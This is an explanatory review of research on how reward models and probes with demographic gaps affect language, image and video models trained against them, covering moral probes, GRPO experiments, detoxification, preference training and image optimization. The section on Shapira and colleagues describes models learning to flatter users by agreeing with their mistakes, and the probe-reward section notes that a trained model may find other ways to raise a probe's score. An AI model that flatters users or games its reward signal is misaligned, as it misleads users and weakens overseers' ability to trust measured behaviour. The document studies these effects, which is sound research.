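People use "good" for deeds, sentences and watches without confusing the three. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models also distinguish these kinds of goodness. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer drugs, then made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. Human raters judged the morality and the grammar separately, and the two sets of ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

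Several models confused the two when they rated the same sentences. Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar score of 9.29 out of 10 to a sentence about funding clean water projects and −3.77 to an equally grammatical one about abandoning children at a rest stop. The table shows how closely the models' ratings matched the human ones.

| Model | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings and human moral ratings | Moral ratings and human grammar ratings |
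|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Moral content distorted the grammar ratings of the first four models, but grammar hardly affected any model's moral ratings.

Ratings of economic value showed a similar pattern. The researchers added an object of known price to the background of each scene, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist. Qwen2.5 7B's economic ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with the morality of the action and only 0.30 with the object's price. GPT-5.4 nano distinguished grammar from morality, but its economic ratings still correlated with morality (0.46).

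The researchers found the same overlap inside the models. They defined a moral direction as the difference between the average hidden states for 48 good actions and 48 bad ones, and it tracked people's ratings of 464 other scenarios. A linear direction can therefore capture clear moral differences, even though Li and colleagues' probes recovered finer ones poorly. At one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' positions along the moral and grammatical directions correlated at 0.75. Suppressing the moral direction made the model better at judging both grammar and price. The correlation between its price judgments and actual prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55.

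The correlation between moral and economic positions also varied by layer. In Qwen2.5 7B, it was 0.37 in an early layer and −0.80 in a middle one. Moving a probe to a different layer could therefore reverse one of its unintended associations.

Models showed the entanglement before any instruction tuning, so it seems to come from pretraining. Cho and colleagues suspect that it arises because the word "good" has many uses.

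Entanglement could create a gap between demographic groups if nonstandard grammar made a text seem less good. A system might then avoid writing in African American Language (AAL), or give less weight to people it quotes in that dialect. This is an inference, because Cho and colleagues did not study demographic groups, and their results count against it for a purely moral probe. Grammatical errors barely changed the moral ratings and had no significant effect on positions along Qwen2.5 7B's moral direction at the layer where the two kinds of value overlapped most.

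The risk is greater for a broader probe fitted to good and bad examples of every kind, including good and bad writing. Suppose such a probe scores AAL responses 0.1 standard deviations lower than otherwise equal responses in mainstream English. If scores are normally distributed, 10 nats of optimization would turn an even split between the two into 61% mainstream English and 39% AAL. Some reward models already have dialect gaps of this kind. The size of a probe's gap is unknown, and the test sentences are a poor guide to it because they contain errors such as "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes", whereas AAL has its own consistent grammatical rules.

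The measured direction of the effect suggests a different risk. If moral content lowers grammar scores, a model that grades essays could mark down a well-written account of violence. Students who had experienced more violence might then receive lower grades for equally good writing.

### Probes as rewards

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to find and correct false claims in its own long answers. They started with about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used web search to check the claims in Gemma's answers. The researchers then fitted probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's hidden states.

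One probe finds factual claims, and a second estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a repair. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. The researchers multiplied the relevant probe's score by ratings for legibility and relevance, and used the result as the reward for 360 steps of reinforcement learning. Because the reward probes read the original model's activations, the trained model could not raise its score just by changing its own hidden states.

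The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of that came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Repairing claims contributed another 13 points, and inserting the repairs into the answer as the model wrote it contributed 35, by making the rest of the answer more accurate. These figures depend on best-of-32 sampling, with the probes choosing among the repairs. Scores on standard benchmarks changed little.

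Two other results make probes attractive as rewards. Scoring the first 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,800, while Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,000. Selecting repairs with the probes also worked better than using Gemma's own 1-to-10 ratings, by nearly 15 percentage points with 256 candidates. Gemma's hidden states therefore contained information that was missing from its ratings.

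This evidence applies only partly to goodness. Gemini could check factual claims against the web, but no comparable source can settle whether an action is good. The probes were also trained on another model's verdicts, so they did not simply measure Gemma's own concept of truth. Prasad and colleagues did not report whether the probes were equally accurate for claims about different groups. Training against a probe can also make its score a less reliable measure of the intended concept, because the model may find other ways to raise the score.

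### Measured group gaps

Researchers do not appear to have tested an explicitly moral probe for demographic gaps. It is less certain that nobody has optimized a system against such a probe, but none of these studies of moral directions did.

The closest evidence concerns pleasantness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, fitted a linear probe to 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words in each of four models. They described a person with 12 traits at once, including race, gender, religion, sexual orientation and social class, and changed the traits one at a time. They applied the probe to the hidden state at the word "person" and reasoned that, in an unbiased model, the score should be the same whatever the traits. That standard is too strict for some traits, such as intelligence, which people generally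 consider desirable.

The experiment also tested whether a model's knowledge about prejudice can reduce its bias. After the model gave a first response to the description, the researchers told it to make sure its understanding was unbiased, then repeated the description. The variance of the pleasantness scores fell by 73% to 88%, depending on the model, which is a drop of roughly 48% to 65% in standard deviation. Much of this drop may not have come from the explicit guidance, because a version without it still reduced the variance by 69% on average.

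Gaps on individual traits shrank less reliably. For each trait, Zhang and colleagues divided the difference between the two groups by the standard deviation of all the scores. This measure fell in only 53% to 70% of cases, and every model had some traits for which it rose significantly. Some of those increases may be less alarming than they look, because the standard deviation fell too. If the standard deviation fell by 48% and the raw difference fell by 30%, the measure would rise by about 35%.

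The models' answers also changed unevenly. Llama-3-8B initially judged that many of the descriptions contradicted common expectations. After the instruction, it changed that answer to "It cannot be evaluated" for 86.5% of those describing a heterosexual person, but only 48.1% of those describing a homosexual person.

A developer could add a similar instruction whenever a goodness probe scores a response, but these results suggest that the instruction would help some groups more than others. The results do not show how much optimization would amplify the remaining gaps, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much scores vary across responses to the same prompt.

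## Experiments that trained language models against biased rewards

An audit can find that a signal scores groups differently, but it takes an experiment to show whether optimizing against that signal widens group differences in behavior. The closest language-model experiments used rewards based on helpfulness, toxic-text detection and general human preferences rather than an explicitly moral signal, and their results conflict.

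### Starting from a nearly neutral model

Demir and colleagues at Meta reported the most complete test in October 2026. They wanted a starting model with very little demographic bias so they could watch any bias develop. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained language model with 4 billion parameters, on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never refer to a person.

The experiments also required prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. An AI model took requests from public collections, including health questions and general chatbot prompts, and wrote two versions of each, one with "black" and one with "white", or one with "female" and one with "male". Another AI model then decided whether the group should affect the answer. For example, it should affect the answer to a request for notable female filmmakers, but not to a request for cooking instructions. The main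 experiment used only the 1,737 pairs where both groups should get the same answer, so any difference in advice, tone or assumed ability counted against the model.

Demir and colleagues used Skywork, a publicly available reward model, and kept it fixed during training. They ran 1,000 steps of standard GRPO, with 16 responses per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.001. They trained on three quarters of the data, tested on the rest, and repeated the run until every quarter had served as the test set.

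### The part of the gap that training can use

Before training, the researchers audited the reward model. They sampled responses from the starting model and scored each one twice, once with its original prompt and once with the version naming the other group. They kept only responses that contained no demographic words, so the response text was identical both times.

| Score difference | All responses | Written for the white or male prompt | Written for the Black or female prompt |
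|---|---|---|---|
| White prompt minus Black prompt | 0.243 | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Male prompt minus female prompt | 0.236 | 0.379 | 0.088 |

The same response scored higher under the white prompt 69% of the time and under the male prompt 74% of the time. The constant part of this preference, about 0.24, cancels in GRPO.

The remaining effect depends on whom the response was written for. A response receives a bonus under its own group's prompt, equal to half the difference between the last two columns, or about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. A typical response written for the white prompt therefore leads one written for the Black prompt by about 0.18 more when the prompt says "white" than when it says "black". For gender, the corresponding figure is 0.29. As a result, training pushes the answers to the two prompts apart.

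The audit may understate this push because it dropped every response that contained a demographic word, which excluded the most obvious kind of tailoring. The starting model also probably tailored its responses very little, since it had learned to answer from conversations without people in them.

The KL penalty offered almost no protection. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so if the standard deviation were 5 points, a nominal λ of 0.001 would act roughly like 0.005. At the ideal optimum, a reward difference of 0.18 would then change the odds between the two responses by a factor of more than a quadrillion. A run of 1,000 steps presumably stops far short of that optimum, so the length of training limits the drift much more than the penalty does.

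### What plain GRPO changed

After training, the model's responses earned higher rewards on 725 prompts unrelated to demographic groups, as intended. Group differences also grew on three of the four kinds of test.

DiscrimEval tests yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Demir and colleagues used 70 scenarios, fixed the person's age at 30, and changed only race and gender. They measured the gap as the average difference in the log odds of "yes". Plain GRPO ended with the largest gap of the five training methods they compared, far larger than the starting model's. The other four were modifications meant to limit bias.

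Log odds can exaggerate a change like this. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% for one group and 88% for another, the log odds differ by about 0.2. If training makes the model more confident and the probabilities rise to 99% and 98.5%, the difference in log odds doubles to about 0.4, while the gap in probability shrinks from 2 percentage points to half a point. Reinforcement learning often makes models more confident, so part of the increase on DiscrimEval may have had little effect on actual decisions.

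Difference Awareness is a multiple-choice test that mixes questions where groups should be treated equally with questions where a real difference, such as a legal one, justifies treating them differently. On the equal-treatment questions, plain GRPO finished with the lowest accuracy of the five methods. In a separate run, the researchers added training prompts for which the group matters. Accuracy on equal-treatment questions fell again, but accuracy on the questions that justify different treatment rose. The most likely explanation is that the model began treating groups differently more often, whether or not the question called for it.

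The clearest changes appeared in free-form answers. Three AI judges rated each response on four criteria:

- whether the advice would stay the same if the group changed
- whether the response assumed the same ability
- whether the tone was neutral
- whether the response avoided unrequested remarks about the group

Ratings on all four fell during plain GRPO.

In the sample answers, the trained model began with ordinary advice when asked how to help "white grandma" find a Medicare plan. For "black grandma", it recommended "culturally competent, patient-centered support", warned of disparities in care, and suggested searching for a "Black Medicare navigator". Asked about the schooling of a typical female chef, it wrote that women chefs excel in areas such as plant-based cuisine. When the student was male, it justified a class assignment in data visualization by its value for technical careers.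 When the student was female, it cited the chance to "showcase creativity and problem-solving".

None of these answers is hostile, and a reader might find the warning about disparities useful. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that their labels involve disputable judgments about when a group should matter. The chef and classroom examples are harder to defend because they rely on stereotypes to answer questions about training and coursework.

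On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, training appeared to reduce bias. The test's questions often leave out the information needed to answer them, and a biased model fills the gap with a stereotype. Every trained model in the main experiment, including the one trained with plain GRPO, was less biased than the starting model on these ambiguous questions and more accurate on questions with enough information. But much of the drift occurred in tone and unrequested advice, which BBQ can't measure because its answers are multiple choice.

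Another measurement links the drift to the reward. For each prompt, the researchers compared the scores of responses written for the group it named with those of responses written for the other group, after swapping the demographic words. The two sets of scores were nearly the same before training. After plain GRPO, the responses written for the prompt's own group scored higher. The model had learned to give each group answers that earn a higher reward when the prompt names that group.

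Part of this separation may come from the word swap itself. The swap turns "Black Medicare navigator" into "White Medicare navigator", which a reward model might score lower simply because it makes little sense. But the swap could only produce such phrases if the language model had started to write group-specific content.

### How far the result extends

Demir and colleagues trained one small model and tested two attributes, each with two values. The prompts usually stated these attributes outright, though few people mention a grandmother's race when they ask about Medicare. In the main experiment, every training prompt named a group, so the model could learn from the bonus at each update. Ordinary training data would offer far fewer such opportunities, and the drift might be slower.

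The result is also harder to interpret because the researchers started with a model they describe as invariant and unhelpful. A model that gives thin answers has little room to treat people differently, and any training that made its answers richer might have brought out associations from pretraining. The cleanest way to test whether the biased reward was responsible would be to train the same model against an equally good reward that ignores demographic cues. The modified methods come closest to that comparison, because they reached similar rewards with better ratings for equal treatment.

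Three AI judges produced the free-form ratings. All three gave the same score to 81% of the starting model's responses to these pairs, but their agreement beyond chance was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect. That figure is low partly because nearly all the scores were high. Each judge also saw only one response and had to infer how the other group's version would read. Averaging over many responses reduces random errors, but it would not help if all three judges scored responses lower for mentioning race.

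Skywork scores general response quality, so we can't use the size of its bonus for tailoring to predict how a moral classifier would score it. A moral classifier could reward tailoring even more if raters saw it as considerate, or penalize it if they saw it as prejudiced.

### Whether the gap predicts the direction

If optimization moves behavior toward whichever group the reward favors, auditing the reward before training should show which way behavior will move. Shapira and colleagues tested this for flattery, where the two groups are responses that agree with a user's mistake and responses that correct it.

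The researchers added false beliefs to factual questions. For example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user challenges an answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses by giving a model different instructions, then scored them all with three public reward models, ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

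The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The researchers then sorted the prompts by whether the reward model had scored agreement or correction higher, and applied best-of-N to a different language model. As the theory predicts, drawing more samples made the selected answer more likely to be flattering on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less likely on prompts where correction had scored higher.

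This is partly true by construction. If a reward model scores agreeing responses higher, picking the highest-scoring response will usually favor agreement. The result is still informative because a gap measured on one model's responses predicted the drift in another's. The agreeing and correcting responses came from different instructions, so they may also have differed in length or warmth. The researchers did not control for these differences, so the "agreement gap" could partly reflect style.

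The evidence from actual training is weaker. Shapira and colleagues compared a publicly available model before and after reinforcement learning with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, and found more flattery afterwards. But agreement had the higher average score on only a minority of prompts, so the number of such prompts does not by itself predict an overall increase in flattery. Larger shifts on those prompts could explain the increase, as could a difference between the reward used to train that model and the ones the researchers audited.

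An auditor could apply the same procedure to demographic groups by generating many recommendations for each of two matched candidates and recording, for each prompt, whose recommendations score higher. The flattery results suggest that this would predict the direction of best-of-N's effect fairly well, but it is unclear how well it would predict the outcome of a long training run.

### Detoxification and minority dialects

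The earliest of these experiments varied the strength of optimization directly. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, took GPT-2 medium, a small early language model, and applied four methods for making its output less toxic. All four relied on online comments that people had labeled as toxic or nontoxic:

- DAPT continues the model's training on nontoxic comments.
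- PPLM adjusts the model's hidden states during writing, using a toxicity classifier that reads them.
- GeDi combines the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on the labeled comments.
- Filtering generates ten responses and returns the one that a classifier scores as least toxic, which is best-of-N with N = 10.

Xu and colleagues measured the damage with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. A perplexity of 50 means the model is about as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely ones. They compared nontoxic tweets in African American Language (AAL) with versions of the same tweets in mainstream English, and collected nontoxic tweets containing identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim".

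Detoxification made harmless text harder to predict, and the effect was much larger for minority language. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on mainstream tweets and 4.3 on tweets that mention minority identities.

Stronger detoxification amplified the existing gap. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAL as on mainstream English. Raising the strength setting in GeDi, which works much like lowering λ, increased that ratio to almost 400.

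Human raters also noticed the difference. The researchers gave each system the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 of them in AAL, and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with GPT-2's. The detoxified systems wrote less toxic text, but their continuations were worse for AAL prompts, especially at staying on topic. Raters chose GeDi's continuation as more relevant half as often for AAL prompts as for mainstream ones.

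Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Earlier research found that annotators unfamiliar with African American Language (AAL) often mistake it for toxic language. Identity terms also become associated with toxicity, because many toxic comments attack minorities. A system optimized against such labels learns to avoid both AAL and identity terms.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately by retraining on corrected labels. The methods were trained on website comments and tested on tweets. If AAL tweets are less like those comments than mainstream tweets are, some of the extra damage would have occurred even with perfect labels. Perplexity is also only an indirect measure of how well a model treats speakers of a dialect, because it measures how well the model predicts the dialect.

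### Preference training that barely moved dialect bias

Newer work with larger models and harmlessness data has not found such a steep decline, although it measured something different. In *Aligning to What?* (2025), Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and tested its attitudes toward speakers of AAL. Hofmann and colleagues had earlier found the strongest hidden racial biases in models already trained on human feedback, but they compared finished models, so they could not show whether that training was responsible.

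The test adapts a method from the study of human prejudice, in which people hear the same message in two accents and describe the speakers. The model reads a tweet in AAL or mainstream English, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "He is". For each personality trait, the researchers take its log probability after the AAL tweet and subtract its log probability after the mainstream one. The average over many tweets is the trait's association score, and a positive score means the model associates the trait more with AAL. Since no tweet states the writer's race, the researchers call any bias found this way *covert*. They measure *overt* bias by naming the racial group.

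Before training, Llama 3 associated both very favorable and very unfavorable traits with speakers of African American Language, and neutral traits with speakers of mainstream English. This pattern largely remained after training with each of three methods: DPO and ORPO, which train directly on human comparisons without a separate reward model, and RLOO, which uses reinforcement learning against one. Longer training and other preference datasets did not remove the bias either. Mistral started with a different pattern and also largely kept it.

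When the tweets had the same meaning in both dialects, DPO raised Llama 3's association scores for traits by 0.175 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.031. Nearly every trait, good or bad, became about 19% more probable after AAL relative to mainstream English. Such a uniform shift does little to change which traits the model links to which dialect.

When the tweets also differed in content, the standard deviation was 0.201, close to the 0.232 for overt bias, so individual covert associations were less rigid in that setting, though the overall trend had the same shape. Fine-tuning the model on ordinary instructions before DPO made the scores much harder to change, and the standard deviations for traits fell to 0.005.

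Barnhart and colleagues conclude that covert bias comes mostly from pretraining and that current preference training is poorly suited to removing it. Their results also count against a simple version of the amplification argument, that any optimization against human preferences makes existing prejudice worse, though they note that training increased covert bias in some cases.

The study is a weaker test of amplification than its range of methods suggests. Only the RLOO runs optimized against a separate learned reward. The researchers did not measure whether the reward model or the human comparisons favored one dialect, or favored linking certain traits to a dialect. Conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness rarely involve completing "He is" after a tweet, so training may have had no such preference to amplify.

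Optimization may also have been mild. The researchers updated the models with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. To check the training, they scored sample responses with two reward models. For some of the trained models, one score rose while the other fell, so it is unclear whether training improved what it was meant to improve. It is therefore not very surprising that bias did not change.

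Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, which had far more training, did differ from the base model. Its covert trait scores came closest to the flat line that indicates no bias, but it linked the great majority of traits to mainstream English. Barnhart and colleagues interpret this as one bias replacing another. Because the comparison includes all of Meta's later training, we cannot tell from it which part caused the difference.

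### OpenAI's models before and after reinforcement learning

In the most favorable result, Eloundou and colleagues found that harmful gender stereotypes fell after reinforcement learning. Their full study covered six OpenAI models and 66 common tasks, using real prompts from ChatGPT users.

The method replays a user's first message as if the user had a different name. A rating model, GPT-4o, then compares the response written for a woman's name with the one written for a man's and labels whether the pair reinforces a harmful stereotype. Because ChatGPT's answers vary at random, a man will sometimes get the stereotypically female answer. The researchers therefore subtract the rate of these reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones. In GPT-4o mini, reversed stereotypes were only about a tenth as common as ordinary ones, so most of what the rater flagged was systematic.

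In the finished models, the net rate was below 0.1% on random English prompts but higher on open-ended tasks. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when users asked for a story, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. GPT-4o mini's responses showed no significant differences in quality by gender or race.

The comparison over training covered four models, each tested after supervised fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning. It used 19 tasks, selected because they had shown bias and covered a range of subjects. Stereotypes fell significantly in all of them, and a line fitted to the results puts the rate after reinforcement learning at about 21% of the rate after supervised fine-tuning.

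One example suggests that training a model to give correct, relevant answers can remove a stereotype simply because the stereotype was part of a bad answer. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini interpreted "What is 44:4" as a ratio of adults to infants when the user was "Melissa" and as a reference to chromosomes and genetic algorithms when the user was "Anthony". Afterwards, it gave both the correct answer, 11. The researchers caution that a single pair of responses proves nothing by itself.

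The ratings from OpenAI's rating model are a reasonable measure of gender stereotypes, with a correlation of 0.86 with the average human rating. Large models from Meta and Anthropic did about as well. For race, the correlation ranged from 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and white names to 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and white names. The before-and-after comparison covered only gender.

Eloundou and colleagues credit the reduction in stereotypes to reinforcement learning "and possibly other post-SFT [supervised fine-tuning] mitigations", so OpenAI may have taken other steps against bias between the two measurements. They do not report what the reward favored or whether it had a group gap. Their results show that the process as a whole reduced these stereotypes in these models, but not that optimizing against a biased reward is safe.

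### Why the results point in different directions

A difference in the rewards could explain much of the disagreement. Skywork scored answers higher when they were written for the group in the prompt, and the policy learned to write them. If OpenAI's reward gave stereotyped answers lower scores, whether for being offensive or wrong, training would have made them rarer by the same mechanism. Checking this would require scores from OpenAI's reward models.

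The models also started with different amounts of bias, which made opposite results more likely. Demir and colleagues had removed most of the visible bias before reinforcement learning began, so it had far more room to grow than to shrink. OpenAI's models still produced stereotypes at that stage, and training could reduce them.

The studies also counted different things as bias. Demir and colleagues counted any unwarranted difference, including extra advice about culturally competent care. Eloundou and colleagues looked for harmful stereotypes, and their rater might have accepted the same advice as harmless. Their finished models still adapted to the user. When the rater compared a story written for a woman's name with one written for a man's, it picked the woman's as the one with a female main character slightly more than half the time (52.7%). A training process could therefore reduce harmful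 stereotypes while increasing tailoring to the user, and each study would detect only one of these changes.

The strength of the cue also matters. OpenAI's models received the user's name from stored information, which is usually irrelevant to the request, whereas Demir and colleagues put the group in the question itself. GPT-4o mini produced about twice as many harmful stereotypes when the name came from ChatGPT's memory feature as when it came from the user's custom instructions.

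A controlled experiment on one small model can show that ordinary GRPO with a public reward model is able to amplify group differences, but not how often this happens in practice. A study of commercial models measures what happened in widely used systems, but it can't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of everything else the developer did. A finding of no change, like that of Barnhart and colleagues, is informative only about biases that the training could be expected to affect.

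A more decisive experiment would train copies of one model against two rewards that differ only in a known group gap, at several values of λ, and measure both stereotypes and tailoring throughout. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of optimization but not the bias in the labels. Demir and colleagues measured the gap in the reward without varying its size. Until someone varies both the strength of optimization and the size of the gap, it will be hard to say how large a gap has to be to change a trained language model's behavior.

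## Experiments that optimized images against a reward model

Image generators make the link between scores and behavior easier to observe, because researchers can optimize a single image and watch the person in it change. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) optimized images against five reward models and separately audited the scores of four of them. PickScore, ImageReward and HPS learned from people's comparisons of generated images. CLIP measures how well an image matches its prompt, and the Aesthetic score rates an image's appearance without using the prompt.

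### Adjusting the starting noise

The generators in this study turn a prompt and an array of random numbers, called noise, into an image in one step. The same prompt with different noise gives a different person, pose and background. The researchers used a method called ReNO, which leaves the generator frozen and changes only the noise:

new ε = ε + η · ∇[K(ε) + w · R(G(ε, p), p)].

Here ε is the noise, G the generator, p the prompt and R the reward. The gradient, ∇, is the direction that increases the bracketed expression fastest, and η sets the step size. K is a regularization term on the noise, and w is the weight on the reward, so a larger w means stronger optimization. Each run took 100 steps, and the researchers repeated the experiment with three generators.

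ReNO starts from one image and makes many small changes that raise its reward, so it can turn a picture of a Black doctor into a picture of a white doctor. The formula exp(δ/λ) does not apply here, because ReNO does not reweight a set of sampled responses.

*Bias at the End of the Score* included a control reward that depends only on the amount of fine detail in an image, because any optimization alters images somewhat. The main text describes the control as rewarding fine detail, but the formula in the supplement rewards the lack of it. Neither version uses anything learned from data about people. The control does not make the other rewards comparable with one another. Their weights ranged from 0.01 for CLIP to 5 for HPS, and their scores have different scales, so some may have influenced the optimization much more strongly than others.

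### Sexualized images

The first experiment used prompts that named a gender and often a race and an everyday activity, such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". An automatic classifier labeled the sexual content of each image as neutral, low, medium or high, and the researchers counted everything except neutral as sexualized.

Optimizing with PickScore raised the rate of sexualized images by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects, so the difference between the female and male rates grew by 12 points. The largest increase, 25 points, came from combining PickScore with the generator PixArt-α.

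A "low" label counts as much as a "high" one, so not all of the 19 points represent explicit images, though the published examples include undressing, sexualized poses and nudity. A second measure, the share of the visible person that is bare body skin, rose 2.3 times as much for female subjects as for male ones.

PickScore's training data may be responsible. Anonymous users of a website wrote their own prompts and chose the images they preferred, and an earlier study found child sexual abuse material in the resulting dataset. Magid and colleagues did not retrain PickScore on other data to test this explanation.

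### Changes of race and gender

In the second experiment, the prompts named an occupation but no demographic group, for example "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". Generators rarely produce diverse people from such prompts, so the researchers first searched for noise that would produce a particular group, such as a Black female doctor. The search often failed to produce the intended demographic group. The classifier labeled 1,114 of the 1,800 starting images white, 461 Black, 147 Asian and 78 Latino.

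The table shows how the labels changed after optimization. The overall shares follow from the study's counts and transition rates.

| Reward | Black to white | White share overall (62% before) | Female to male | Male to female | Female share overall (49% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 86.1% | 95% | 16.2% | 12.6% | 47% |
| ImageReward | 80.5% | 90% | 38.6% | 9.6% | 35% |
| CLIP | 32.8% | 67% | 25.8% | 13.4% | 43% |
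| PickScore | 8.0% | 54% | 11.1% | 11.9% | 49% |
| Aesthetic | 5.7% | 44% | 8.3% | 6.4% | 48% |
| Control | 10.4% | 61% | 8.8% | 3.1% | 46% |

Optimizing against HPS or ImageReward changed most Black subjects into people the classifier labeled white, about eight times as often as the control did. The effect on Asian subjects was similar, with 93.2% labeled white after optimization against HPS and 83.7% against ImageReward, compared with 15.0% under the control. The result for Latino subjects, 88.5% with HPS and 64.1% with ImageReward, is less secure because a third of them were labeled white even under the control.

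The gender results depend more on the comparison with the control. ImageReward turned female subjects into male ones over four times as often as the control did, and CLIP about three times as often. HPS turned almost as many men into women as women into men, so the overall gender balance hardly changed.

PickScore and the Aesthetic score shifted the racial mix the other way. Under PickScore, 16.1% of white subjects became Black, while 8.0% of Black subjects became white.

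The researchers also ran the optimization in reverse, adjusting the noise to lower the reward. With HPS, the overall white share fell to about 52%, as expected if the reward favors white subjects. With ImageReward, it stayed near 63%, so that model's effect on the white share does not simply reverse when the optimization is reversed.

These figures come from a deliberately diverse set of starting images, not the generators' usual output, so they do not show how much a deployed system would change. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, 2026) optimized 300 images from PixArt-α, using ordinary noise and prompts such as "a photo of a face". Their classifier labeled every face white before optimization as well as after, so by this measure the base policy had no racial diversity to lose.

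### The score audit

Magid and colleagues then tested whether the reward models' scores differ by demographic group. They used three datasets of matched images that vary mainly in race and gender: one of faces, one of people in various occupations, and one of people in various jobs and settings. Some matched images also differ in earrings, facial hair or background.

Each reward model scored the images against prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person" or "a photo of a nurse". For each model, dataset and prompt, the researchers fitted the regression

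score = β₀ + β₁ · race + β₂ · gender + β₃ · (race × gender) + error.

They first rescaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The coefficients β₁ and β₂ estimate the gaps by race and gender, and β₃ shows whether the gender gap differs between races. They also ranked the images in each matched set by score and averaged the ranks for each race.

HPS and ImageReward ranked white subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest, whether the prompt was flattering or not. CLIP generally ranked Black subjects last. VQAScore, which the optimization experiments did not include, ranked white subjects above Black subjects for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones, a pattern closer to a stereotype than to a general preference for white faces.

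On average, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps named a job. The gaps also correlated with US employment statistics, with men scoring higher in jobs held mostly by men and women in jobs held mostly by women. However, men also scored higher in many jobs with a female majority, while women did not score higher in jobs with a male majority. The effects were weaker in the occupational dataset, where uniforms and backgrounds gave the models other evidence of the job.

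Strong optimization against these scores could exaggerate the real employment shares, for instance by making nearly every pilot a man.

### How well the audit predicts the drift

In the audit, HPS and ImageReward ranked white subjects highest. Optimizing images against these two models also produced by far the largest shifts toward white subjects. Magid and colleagues suggest that the score gap could directly explain the shift.

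The finer predictions are less accurate. CLIP ranked Black subjects last, yet optimizing with it changed subjects to white more often when they were Asian (40.1%) than when they were Black (32.8%). PickScore had a weak form of the same racial preferences, but optimizing with it reduced the share of white subjects. HPS and ImageReward both scored white men above white women, but only optimizing with ImageReward greatly reduced the share of women. The audit also compared people of different groups without varying their clothing or pose, so it could not have predicted the sexualized images.

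Part of the mismatch may arise because optimization changes many features at once. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and found that in four of five preference models, including PickScore and HPSv2.1, scores rose most with attractiveness. In their survey, 47 participants also tended to rank the real photographs they found more attractive as better in quality, even when asked only about image quality. If common ideas of beauty favor young or feminine faces, a reward for attractiveness will change the age and gender of the people in the images.

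Optimizing noise with HPSv2.1 turned 61 faces from male to female and only 3 from female to male, whereas Magid and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of changes in each direction with HPS. The two studies used different prompts and classifiers, and possibly different versions of HPS. When Mannering and colleagues instead fine-tuned a generator of celebrity faces against PickScore, non-white faces often became white, although optimizing noise with PickScore had left about 91% of Black subjects Black. The direction of demographic change therefore depends on the generator and the optimization method as well as the reward.

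### Training video generators against known gaps

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) came closer to varying the size of the gap while holding the training method fixed. They fine-tuned one video generator against several image reward models, two of which they built themselves from 2.94 million pairs of images. For one of these two models, they always marked the image of a man as preferred, and for the other, the image of a woman.

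The experiments measured each reward model's gender gap on generated images of people doing 42 activities. After training, the generator was prompted for videos of people, such as "an East Asian person" baking, and three vision-language models labeled the person's gender in each video.

| Reward used in training | Score gap, men minus women (standard deviations) | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
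| None (starting model) | n/a | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Built to favor men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Built to favor women | −0.74 | 65% |

The sign of the gap predicted the direction of change in all five cases. Where the reward favored women, it made the output more balanced by offsetting the starting model's strong tendency to show men.

The size of a reward's gap poorly predicted how much the generator changed. HPSv2.1 had a much smaller gap than the reward built to favor women, yet it moved the generator slightly further. One possible reason is that training against any reward for image quality makes this generator show more women. Cai and colleagues' results cannot rule out this explanation because they chose not to train against a neutral reward, which they argued would reinforce the existing imbalance.

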